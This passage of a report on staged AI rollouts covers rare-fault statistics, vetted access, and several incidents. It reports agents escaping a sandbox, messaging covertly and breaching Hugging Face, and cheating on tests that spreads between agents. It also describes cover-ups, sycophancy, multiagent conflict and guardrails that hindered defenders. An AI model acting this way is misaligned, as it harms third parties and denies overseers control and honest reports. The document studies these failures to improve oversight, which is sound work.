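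When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)^*n* is close to *e*^(−*pn*). For a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, this has to fall to 5%, which happens when *pn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. So a developer needs about 3/*p* conversations.

Take a stage with 10,000 users who each have 10 conversations a day, or 100,000 conversations a day in total:

- A fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations needs about 300,000 conversations, or three days.
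- A fault that occurs once in 10 million needs about 30 million conversations, or 300 days.

A first stage that lasts only a few days can therefore help find common faults if enough people use the model, but it is almost useless for finding rare ones. Even in a 30-day stage of this size, the rarer fault has about a 26% chance of occurring at all. After general release, at a billion conversations a day, it would occur about 100 times a day.

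These figures assume that somebody notices every occurrence. If users and monitors notice only a tenth of them, the effective rate is *p*/10 and detection takes ten times as long. The more common fault then takes 30 days to detect, and the rarer one takes 3,000 days, or more than eight years. One sighting may also look like a fluke. For a 95% chance of at least three occurrences, a developer needs about 6.3/*p* conversations, roughly twice as many as for one.

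By the same arithmetic, the 24-hour review probably had little chance of catching the cover-ups. Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cases in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code. At a rate of one in a million, the testers would have needed about three million transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one case, and with 100,000 they would have had about a 10% chance. Testers can improve these odds by creating situations that tempt the model to hide something, but they have to think of those situations first.

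A spotless record only puts an upper limit on how often a fault occurs. If *n* conversations pass without the fault, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million clean conversations put the rate below one in a million, assuming perfect detection, which still allows up to 1,000 occurrences in a billion conversations, or one day's use at that volume. A gate that requires "no serious incidents" therefore means little unless it also sets a minimum amount of use.

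Observation can fail altogether. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people took part, and the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. In 133 million exchanges, even a request that occurs once in 44 million would probably have come up, but the company learned nothing about such requests from nearly a year of use, because nobody could have found them without going back to the raw transcripts.

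### Forecasting beyond the trial

Developers can sometimes predict faults that they have not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it refuses a dangerous question 999 times in 1,000, a single test will almost certainly record a refusal, yet the question has a 0.1% chance of drawing out a harmful answer. They call this chance the question's elicitation probability. For *n* questions with different probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

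1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

This is the earlier formula without the assumption of equal rates. Most of the risk often comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, and the researchers found that the highest probability rises in a regular way as the number of questions grows. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of questions. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of questions.

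One test of this forecasting method used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 requests, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but the usual alternative is to report that nothing happened in 900 tries. The forecasts are sensitive to which ten questions happen to score highest. They also depend on later users asking the same kinds of questions as the testers, and on attackers not adapting.

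### Where independence fails

The 3/*p* rule requires conversations to be independent draws from the same pool, and those of a developer's early users may not be. Some faults depend more on the person than on the conversation. Suppose one user in 100,000 has a medical condition that makes a certain kind of advice dangerous. A group of 10,000 users has about a 10% chance of including such a person, and keeping the same group for another year will not raise that chance. To find faults like this, a developer has to admit more users, and more varied ones.

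The rate of successful attacks during a quiet trial is a poor guide to the rate afterwards, because attackers search for weaknesses. A string of text that defeats the safeguards might never turn up in a billion ordinary conversations, but a skilled person may find it in a week, and once that person shares it, anyone can use it in every conversation. A developer learns more about this risk by paying people to attack the model, and the useful measure is hours of skilled effort rather than number of conversations.

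AI agents can influence one another too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy that test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. Vaid also placed agents in teams with a shared record of their work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

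Rejecting the cheat helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater in each and no labels on any agent's work. The share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

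Many agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, whereas only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it, so being in a team was not enough to cause the problem.

The results also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The study is strong evidence that cheating can spread among agents, but it shows little about how often this happens in ordinary work.

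Contagion makes faults arrive in clusters, so the formula can underestimate how many tasks are needed to reveal them. Imagine that an agent starts to cheat once in a million tasks and that 199 others then copy it. The average rate is 200 in a million, or one in 5,000, so by the formula 15,000 tasks would be enough to reveal the fault. But outbreaks begin only once in a million tasks, so the developer would need about three million. And if early users run one agent at a time, they may never see an outbreak, however long the stage lasts. Vaid therefore recommends that developers test agents while letting them see other agents' graded work. During its pilot of Mythos 5, Anthropic detected at least one "multiagent turf war", in which agents working in parallel used aggressive tactics against one another over shared resources. The number of agents allowed to work together should therefore also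 increase in steps.

### A sample protocol

The protocol below is an illustration. No developer has adopted it, and its round numbers were chosen to make the reasoning easy to follow. It assumes a hosted model, a company with 2,000 staff and a service that handles a billion conversations a day.

| Stage | Users and limits | Minimum duration and use | Measurements | Gate to the next stage | Who decides |
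|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restricted internal use | 50 testers; no access to company systems | 7 days; 30,000 test runs, including 1,000 that last several hours | Dangerous capabilities; attempts to steal weights, exceed permissions or hide actions | No unexplained attempt at theft or concealment; monitors catch 90% of planted violations | Head of safety |
| 2. Wide internal use | 2,000 staff; agents act under monitoring, first alone and then in teams | 30 days; 3 million conversations | Unauthorised actions; spread of bad behaviour between agents | No irreversible harm; fewer than 10 serious unauthorised actions, each with a known cause | Safety committee |
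| 3. Vetted outside users | 10,000 people at 200 organisations | 30 days; 3 million conversations; 1,000 hours of attacks by hired experts | Incidents that users report; successful attacks; wrongful refusals | No severe fault without a tested repair; no attack that works across many dangerous requests | Safety committee, after written advice from an outside reviewer |
| 4. One per cent of traffic | Customers chosen at random | 15 days; 150 million conversations | Rates of harm and complaint, compared with the old model | No serious harm more common than with the old model; a successful rehearsal of the switch back | Head of safety and head of product, who must both agree |
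| 5. Ten per cent of traffic | Customers chosen at random | 15 days; 1.5 billion conversations | The same rates, by language, country and age group | The same conditions, met in every group | The same two people |
| 6. General release | All customers | No end; formal review after 90 days | The same rates, plus slow effects such as dependence on the model | Return to stage 5 if serious harm doubles | Safety officer on duty, at once; the committee reviews the decision later |

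If people and monitors notice a tenth of all occurrences, the first stage should reveal faults that occur about once in 1,000 runs, the second and third about once in 100,000, the fourth about once in 5 million, and the fifth about once in 50 million. The third stage is no more sensitive than the second, but it brings in people who do not work for an AI company and who use the model for other things. The fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would occur about 15 times during the fourth stage, and there is about a 78% chance that somebody would notice it at least once. If nobody did, it would occur ten times a day in the fifth stage, and somebody would notice it about once a day. Under an immediate general release, it would have occurred 100 times a day from the start.

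A model that fails a gate is usually trained further, and evidence about the earlier version does not fully carry over to the retrained one. Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview at several points because of what it saw in internal use, and it believes the final version is much better behaved. A developer following the protocol would have to restart the count for any behaviour that the retraining might have changed, and would be tempted to decide that few behaviours were affected.

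The five stages before general release take at least 97 days, which is long enough to use up many companies' lead over their nearest rival. The developer could shorten the second stage by having its staff run more agents under supervision, since three million conversations in ten days are about as informative as three million in thirty. The third stage would be harder to shorten, because the outside organisations need time to build the model into their own work, and some faults will appear only after they do.

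## Giving a model to vetted users first

Vetted access means releasing a model only to approved users. The developer usually checks and approves them, but a government approved customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Vetted access can serve two purposes. People often confuse them, but a programme can serve one well and the other badly. The first is to learn about the model from users who will report problems and are unlikely to abuse it. This requires a varied group doing ordinary work, and the developer can widen access as soon as it has its answers. The second is to give defenders, the people who protect computer systems, time to fix weaknesses in those systems before attackers gain the same capability. For this, the developer should choose the organisations whose software matters most, even if they are all similar, and widen access only after they have repaired what they found.

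### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview found zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploited them without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes this skill to the model's general ability with code, since a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find its flaws. If that is right, any company that builds a model good enough at programming will probably find that it is also good at hacking.

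On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available, because the skill that helps defenders find flaws would also help attackers exploit them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. In its assessment under that policy, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment covered known and new chemical and biological weapons, misbehaving models and the automation of research, but not customers using the model to hack.

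The conditions Anthropic had set in advance would have allowed it to release Mythos Preview to everyone. The people who chose to give it to vetted users first deserve credit, but outsiders can't count on such choices when the policy doesn't require them.

### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic instead gave the model to a group of organisations through Project Glasswing. It named 12 launch partners, including itself. The others were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the network-equipment maker Cisco; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

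The terms restricted users to cybersecurity work. Anthropic priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $125 per million output tokens, but committed up to $100 million in credits to cover usage. It also promised $4 million to open-source security organisations.

The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May, they had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. In October, Anthropic said the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic expected the true effect to be at least five times larger because only some of the partners had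 answered its survey.

But a flaw is still dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix, and there is much less evidence about fixes. Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws it found in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. These examples are encouraging, but the 129,000 figure includes only flaws found, so it doesn't show how many the partners had repaired.

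Anthropic does publish such a count for open-source software, which it scanned itself. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, analysed the figures for 2 November. The table gives the results, which Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

| Open-source flaws, as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws Anthropic says it found | 37,966 |
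| Entries in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Duplicates among those entries | 1,654 |
| Entries Anthropic withdrew | 419 |
| Real, distinct flaws in the ledger | 5,276 |
| Not yet reported to the software's maintainers | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Fixed | 217 |

The 217 fixes are about 0.6% of all the flaws found, but maintainers could not fix flaws that nobody had told them about. They had fixed about 4% of the 5,083 ledger flaws they had been told about. Only 15 of those fixes had appeared since Garrity's previous analysis in September, and at that pace the backlog would last for decades. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, but it would have to miss a great many to change these conclusions.

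Too few people are available to handle the vulnerability reports. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and by May several had told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched. Some asked it to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool cURL, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. Of those, he found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described real but minor ones.

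Companies that fix their own code do better. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Security, an Anthropic product that ran on a less capable, publicly available model. More engineers would therefore have helped many defenders more than early access to a stronger model. Anthropic (2026) launched a follow-up programme in October and conceded that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

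It is hard to tell whether the head start prevented attacks. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 300 published flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing. Defenders may have fixed the other 298 before attackers could use them, or attackers may not have considered them worth exploiting.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could break into a well-defended browser, reached its first customers in September, five months after Mythos Preview. Astra came with safeguards, so its release did not necessarily end the defenders' advantage. The advantage will end when attackers get a model of this kind whose safeguards they can remove or reliably evade.

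### Google's restrictions on Gemini 4

Google restricted a less powerful model before it restricted Gemini 4. In July 2026 it offered Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and patching flaws, only to governments and trusted partners. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* noted that Google had published no selection criteria. In September Google set up the Fairwind Program, a limited-access programme for the same kinds of users, which Flynn (2026) introduced in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the aim as giving a head start to high-priority defenders, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services.

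On 30 September, Google gave its strongest model yet, Gemini 4 Argon, to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). According to Schenck (2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*), Google would widen access to paying subscribers once it was convinced that the model was robust enough. On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the model was available to everyone.

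Thirteen days is a very short head start. Anthropic found that a severe flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, so a partner that discovered one on the first day might still have been patching it when the public got the model. The software industry usually allows 90 days between discovering a flaw and disclosing it. Google's condition, that the model be robust enough, better suits the purpose of learning. But a few security specialists can teach a developer only certain things, such as how well the model resists attack.

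In October Google limited its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to selected users too. If Google continues to do this, the public will usually be one model behind those users.

### One model for two groups of users

Anthropic has mostly moved from restricting access to a whole model to restricting some of the model's capabilities. In early June, it still said nobody had safeguards good enough for a general release of a model like Mythos Preview. When it released Fable 5 later that month, it avoided this problem by sending hacking requests to an older model.

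In November Anthropic again released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

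This arrangement gives the public most of the model's abilities immediately, so the developer learns from ordinary use, while reserving the dangerous abilities for approved defenders. But it also lets attackers reach the model. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.2, whereas an attacker first had to gain access to Mythos Preview, so the filters are now the main obstacle. Since OpenAI expects any model of this type to have some jailbreaks, this is a real loss of protection. It may explain why Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models later in November until its filters improve.

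### How vetting works

A developer that vets an applicant needs to know who the applicant is, whether it has a legitimate use for the model, and whether it can keep others out. Anthropic required each of the roughly 150 organisations that joined Glasswing in June to meet its security requirements first. For other security professionals it runs the Cyber Verification Program, which since October has had three levels of access:

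- Defense Access is for defensive work, such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software.
- Red Team Access adds attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to be tested.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of organisations with authority to test safety systems.

How much Anthropic's filters block depends greatly on the user's access level. On a set of 50 hacking tasks, they stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first request on every task when the user had no special access. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. If Anthropic approves the wrong person for Defense Access, the filters still prevent most of the harm. They prevent very little at the Red Team level, so preventing misuse there depends far more on vetting users correctly.

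Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that public models block most security work because the same request can come from a defender or an attacker. If a user asks how to break into a certain kind of server, the developer can judge which one they are much better by knowing who they are than by reading the request.

A contract can limit the model to certain work, as the Glasswing terms did, and give the developer clear grounds to cut off a customer who breaks the terms. That should deter a reputable company, which has a lot to lose, but it will hardly deter a spy who has taken over an employee's account. The developer also needs a record of what users do in order to notice a breach. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the programme as an exchange in which specialists accept closer monitoring and get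 models without the usual filters.

Logging creates a risk for those specialists, because the logs may contain details of flaws they have not yet fixed, which would be very useful to a thief. Exemptions can also go wrong. When Anthropic switched off its biology filters for contractors, it also switched off the logging. Developers need to keep more complete logs for users with fewer filters than for the public.

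Even careful vetting becomes less reliable as a programme grows. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use the model, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* organisations does so is 1 − 0.99^*n*:

- 50 organisations: about 40%
- 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing after June: about 87%
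- 1,000 organisations: more than 99.9%

Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need advanced tools of this kind. With that many users, a developer should assume that somebody unauthorised is using the model and put more effort into finding them.

### The reported break-in

Unauthorized users may have gained access to Mythos Preview on its first day. Fortune (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that a small group got in partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the members communicated through a private Discord channel and gained access on the day Anthropic announced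 Glasswing.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and said it had found no sign that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg reported that the group involved had used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

If this account is right, the failure had little to do with the 50 or so partners, because the group got in through a contractor. The group's continuous use of the model is more troubling than the original guess, because monitoring should have revealed an unknown group using the company's most restricted model. Still, a leak to a few curious people is much less harmful than a general release. The weights also stayed on computers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, so the company could still cut off the group's access. Giving a model to vetted users first can be worthwhile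 even if others get in, provided the developer can detect them and shut them out.

### What vetted users cannot teach a developer

Glasswing's partners were mostly security teams at large organisations, and their terms limited them to security work. Even a year of observing them might not show a developer how the model responds to a lonely teenager or a patient who asks about a drug. Anthropic considered its tests of user wellbeing and political bias "less relevant" for Mythos Preview because so few people would use it. That was reasonable for a model that would never reach the public, but it means the trial gave little reason to trust a later, public model on those subjects.

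Glasswing's purpose was to protect software, so it didn't need to include teenagers among its users. But months of use by security engineers without incident don't prove that a model is ready for everyone. Before a general release, the model needs another stage with ordinary users, such as the random one per cent of traffic in the sample protocol.

### Large firms, small defenders and other countries

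Early access also gives companies a commercial advantage. Several launch partners sell security products, and using the best model months before their competitors may help them build better ones. Restricting the model to cybersecurity does not prevent this. Google also got an early look at a rival's best model, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon all offered the model through their cloud services.

The main reply is that flaws in these companies' software put the most people at risk. For most of the organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good argument for letting Microsoft scan Windows, but a much weaker one for letting a security company improve the products it sells. A developer could allow the first use but not the second by letting partners use the model early only on their existing code. It could also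 publish its selection criteria, or let a neutral third party choose the users, so that a rejected competitor would at least know why it was rejected.

Small defenders can benefit without using the model. A hospital that runs Windows, for example, is safer once Microsoft fixes a flaw and the hospital installs the fix. But a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that update slowly may be worse off for a while. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects, which helps those that can act on the results. It also points out that publicly available models already find many vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones.

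All the outside launch partners were based in the United States. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the June expansion reached organisations in more than 15 countries, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had received access. The expansion still left out most countries. A developer can reasonably worry that a foreign government would use the model for attack as well as defence, but it can reasonably worry about its own government doing so too.

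### Holding back a discovery

Developers can also withhold what a model has found. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, took this assurance as a strong sign that no "cryptography apocalypse" is imminent.

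The purpose is again to give defenders time, but a finding is harder to contain than a hosted model, because anyone who learns how an attack works can explain it to others, and nobody can take the knowledge back. Repair is also slower because these weaknesses are in the mathematics. No single company can patch them, so everyone who relies on the affected methods has to switch to different ones. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

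Secrecy may not last that long. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months, which suggests that a third could too. The statement acknowledges that laboratories outside America are also doing this research. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge the assurance that there is no immediate threat, because they can't examine the weaknesses.

Other countries depend on much the same cryptography as the United States, so they have reason to resent that its government heard about the weaknesses first. But any government or company can protect itself without knowing what they are, by starting to switch now to the replacement methods that the US standards institute NIST has published. These methods rely on different mathematics, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect them.

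## Noticing unexpected harm during a rollout

During a rollout, a developer has to notice harms, including those that testers did not think to look for before release. It can miss one because nothing records it, because nobody reads the records, or because whoever reads them mistakes the harm for something else. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed accounts of serious problems they missed, so outsiders can see where several of the usual methods fail.

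### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most direct way to notice unexpected harm is an A/B test, a randomized comparison of the new and old versions that a canary deployment makes possible. It reveals differences only in what the developer measures. OpenAI learned how much this limitation matters when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed model updates. It ran the new version on fixed sets of questions, checked it for safety, and had experienced staff talk to it at length in what the company informally called "vibe checks". If all went well, the company ran an A/B test with a small number of users.

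The April version combined several changes, some meant to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT to the model's reinforcement learning. In this part of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

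Each change had looked beneficial by itself. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer earns 9 points from the main signal and 5 from user approval, while a flattering answer earns 6 and 9. The total score depends on the weight of each signal:

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 |
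| 0.6 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one after one change that moves a tenth of the weight to user approval, but a second such change reverses the order, even though testing either change alone would have shown no problem.

The April version generally did well on the fixed tests, and users in the A/B test liked it. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the positive test results, and it launched the update.

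The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model praised virtually any idea a user put to it, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported even delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI added that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore in full use for three or four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

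### When approval and harm rise together

The A/B test was not a very independent check, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and then judged it partly by the same kind of data. A model trained to get approval will also tend to get it in the test.

A bigger test would not have helped. Suppose 60% of users like a flattering new version, compared with 50% for the old one, but the new version also leads one user in a thousand to make a terrible decision. That user may well press thumbs-up too, after being praised for the decision. Adding more users to the test would make the developer more certain that people like the new version, but it would not reveal the terrible decisions.

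To notice the harm, the developer needs a measure that doesn't depend on how pleased the user is at that moment. It could check whether the model still disagrees with people who are plainly wrong, or ask users a month later how the advice turned out. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is a better measure, but people can stay satisfied with something that is bad for them.

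The testers' unease was probably the best evidence OpenAI had before the launch. A company would be hard to run if any vague discomfort stopped a product, but a developer can delay a launch until someone has devised a test for what is bothering the testers.

OpenAI promised to let behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and personality issues block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, run an extra trial with volunteers in some cases, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

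Outsiders can check some of these promises more easily than others. Anyone can read the release notes, but a launch that OpenAI cancels because a tester disliked the model leaves no public record. OpenAI's blocking alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra is in the spirit of the promise. But it tested whether the model stays within its limits, so it doesn't show that flattery would now stop a launch.

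### Classifiers and conversation statistics

Automated classifiers can check far more conversations than people can, and they don't depend on anyone complaining. But somebody has to decide in advance what each classifier should detect, so one built to detect conversations about biological weapons will not flag flattery.

A classifier can also count a harmful refusal as a success. In July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company's staff first tried to defend themselves with a model from a leading American laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that the model's guardrails hindered them, so they switched to an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The refusals may have looked like blocked attacks in the American laboratory's statistics.

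Developers can look for problems they have no classifier for by studying patterns across many conversations. In a privacy-preserving analysis, software sorts the conversations by subject and staff see only totals. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations in Anthropic's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of them, and broke the company's election rules in about 0.002%.

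A developer can use figures like these to decide which subjects deserve more testing. The smallest ones are unreliable, since 0.002% of 250,000 conversations is only five. The figures also cover only what people ask about, not whether the answers were right. If someone asks for a registration deadline and gets the wrong date, the conversation looks ordinary.

### Complaints, rewards and threat intelligence

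Users spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days because it was easy to see. They are much less likely to report that a model gave them a wrong deadline, since they asked because they didn't know the right one. People harmed by a model that agrees with them may not feel they have anything to complain about.

Some companies pay outsiders to find faults. The money attracts people with more skill and patience than most users have, but they concentrate on whatever the company pays for. They also need a fault they can demonstrate on demand, so this method is better suited to finding jailbreaks than a slow increase in loneliness among users.

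Threat intelligence means studying particular attackers, including the accounts they use, what they discuss, and what other companies know about them. OpenAI did a simple form of this in 2019, when its staff watched forums for people planning to misuse GPT-2. Threat intelligence can expose a campaign in which each request looks harmless, but it works best on groups that somebody already suspects. It doesn't help with accidents, which have no attacker to study.

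### Testing the product that people use

Independent testers can catch a wrong deadline because they can ask questions whose answers they already know. In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and for Anthropic's Claude the rate was one in three. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, which programmers use to connect a model to their own software. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web interface.

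Anthropic's point is reasonable in principle, because a consumer product contains more than the model. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now includes information on registration, deadlines and polling places that the organisation Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. Someone who tests the model through a developer interface may never see that information. In a similar test involving about 50 experts, half of the answers were inaccurate. Its organisers acknowledged in a 2024 Las Vegas Sun article that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots.

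If Claude did about as badly on the web as through the developer interface, missing safeguards explain little of its error rate. Other companies also build products on the developer interface, so its answers matter to their users. Anthropic could largely settle how much the missing safeguards matter by asking both versions the same questions and publishing the results.

Even a good test of the right product goes out of date. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that voting rules differ by state and often by county, and can change between elections. Test results can also improve more than the product does. States United's *AI and Elections* tested two products in two rounds, and factual errors fell from 6.9% to zero for Google AI and from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT. Many answers were still incomplete and failed to send voters to the official sources they needed, which a count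 of errors alone would have missed.

### How OpenAI noticed its agents' break-in

The most serious cases of 2026 happened before release, while developers were testing what their models could do. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, mainly a research model it never meant to release, with some safeguards switched off as usual.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes 898 tasks in which each AI agent had to break into a piece of software inside a sealed environment and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They began leaving each other messages in a shared service that supplied software packages, used the same service to reach the internet, and went to Hugging Face to look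 for the answers.

The timeline below combines that account with the technical report that OpenAI published alongside it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; responders trace it to an evaluation, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
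| 4–7 July | The agents' activity makes the shared service crash; OpenAI blocks the weaknesses it has found and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network |
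| 20 July | OpenAI makes the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the break-in began, but some of its staff had seen warning signs almost eight weeks before that. The responders in June had worked out that agents were using the shared service as a message board. The leaders who dealt with the July crash did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, so they treated the crash as a security fault, fixed it and let the tests continue. More data would not have helped much, because the company had failed to pass on and interpret the data it already had.

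The first public statement, by OpenAI (2026), said that the company's security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the alert on 19 July, but readers did not learn what had happened in May and June until five weeks after the statement.

OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these evaluations. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. The new rule for the most severe alerts is probably just as important. In June, the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it, but staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

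### What Anthropic found when it looked

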